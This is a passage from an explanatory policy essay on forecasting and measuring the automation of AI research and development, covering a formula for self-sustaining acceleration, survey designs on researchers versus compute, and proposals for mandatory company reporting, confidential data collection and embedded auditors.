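That one share could rule out a lot. In one version of their model, the research a company gains from each extra point on the ECI is roughly:

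gain per point = share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers × γ

Here γ is the value of smarter AI researchers relative to more of them, not the weight of compute as it was earlier. They put it between 0.15 and 0.3. The loop sustains itself if the gain is at least about 15% a point. To reach that with γ at 0.3, companies would have to spend just over half of their R&D budgets on running AI researchers. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. If software efficiency is growing fast enough to lower the threshold to 7%, a quarter of the budget would be enough with γ at 0.3.

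If OpenAI reported a share of 5%, self-sustaining acceleration would be implausible, while 40% would leave the question open. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of γ, which comes from 2023 estimates that combine two studies of different tasks and models. Companies could update γ by testing how many copies of an older model it takes to match a newer one on research tasks.

To find out whether a shortage of chips would hold research back, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI agents as the extra labour. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

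Doubling is probably too small a change for this. The table uses the earlier formula for research effort, weights labour and compute equally, and holds compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

No manager can reliably tell 1.33 from 1.46. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the cases much better, and managers who have rapidly increased their use of agents may have some relevant experience.

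Forecasters also need to know which parts of AI development are improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new networks. Some of the easier improvements can yield only limited gains, so if AI contributes mostly to these, a burst of progress is more likely than a lasting acceleration. Estimates of training efficiency at several model sizes would also help, but since 2024 companies have published little about how much compute they use to train models.

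None of this would show whether better AI researchers lead to AI that is good at other work. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether that amount falls as AI R&D becomes more automated. If it falls, Reed's argument that AI companies lack practice material for most jobs weakens. It would also help to know how well skills learned in simulations carry over to real work, since many fields advance by trial and error, which takes time however clever the researcher is.

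### Proposals for mandatory reporting

Companies publish some of this information voluntarily, but they choose what to release and may prefer figures that impress investors. Chan and colleagues say policymakers should consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover:

- what limits AI progress, including how companies divide R&D spending between people, experiments and AI researchers
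- how much of the research AI does, and how fast software efficiency is improving
- how companies oversee AI in important research decisions, and any incidents involving internal systems

The existing rules they review, including laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. Toner and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. They say the US government could use its existing powers under the Defense Production Act to require private reports.

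Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, but they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the actual danger, and a vague one is hard to enforce. Reporting doesn't require a government to know in advance which theory is right.

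The main objection to disclosure is that a breakdown of research compute could show rivals which methods a company is prioritizing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. But there are so few frontier companies that totals would give little protection. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Publishing ranges, or delaying publication by several months, would protect companies better but make the figures less useful.

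Legal requirements could also make companies less open. Workshop participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. If the law required disclosure, company lawyers might have more say over what staff could tell officials. The required indicators might also be out of date within a year or two. Toner and colleagues suggest informal requests and voluntary partnerships where possible. These are easier to change, but they depend on companies' goodwill, and companies may have the most to hide when their research is going fastest.

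Some of these measures are much harder to collect than others. Companies already know their headcount and spending. Time-tracking software takes more work and raises privacy concerns, because it monitors employees. The most laborious measure is a regular review of faults in AI-generated work, which requires companies to record who or what checked each piece of code or analysis and whether anyone later found a mistake. Chan and colleagues would apply the strongest requirements only to companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI R&D or above a set level of ability, so smaller developers could avoid most of the burden.

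They also suggest placing outside auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. The auditors could examine secret data and publish only their conclusions. Permanent teams the size of METR's at five companies would need only about a dozen people in total, but these would have to be experts whom the companies also want to hire. Unlike METR, the teams would need a legal right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

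Even good data may not lead to action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that companies publishing figures on automation haven't said which numbers would lead them to limit automation. Anthropic does have a threshold for faster progress, but people still disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

How often data is published also matters. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do and to develop safeguards. The rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads took only five months, so an annual report might not have shown it until it was over.
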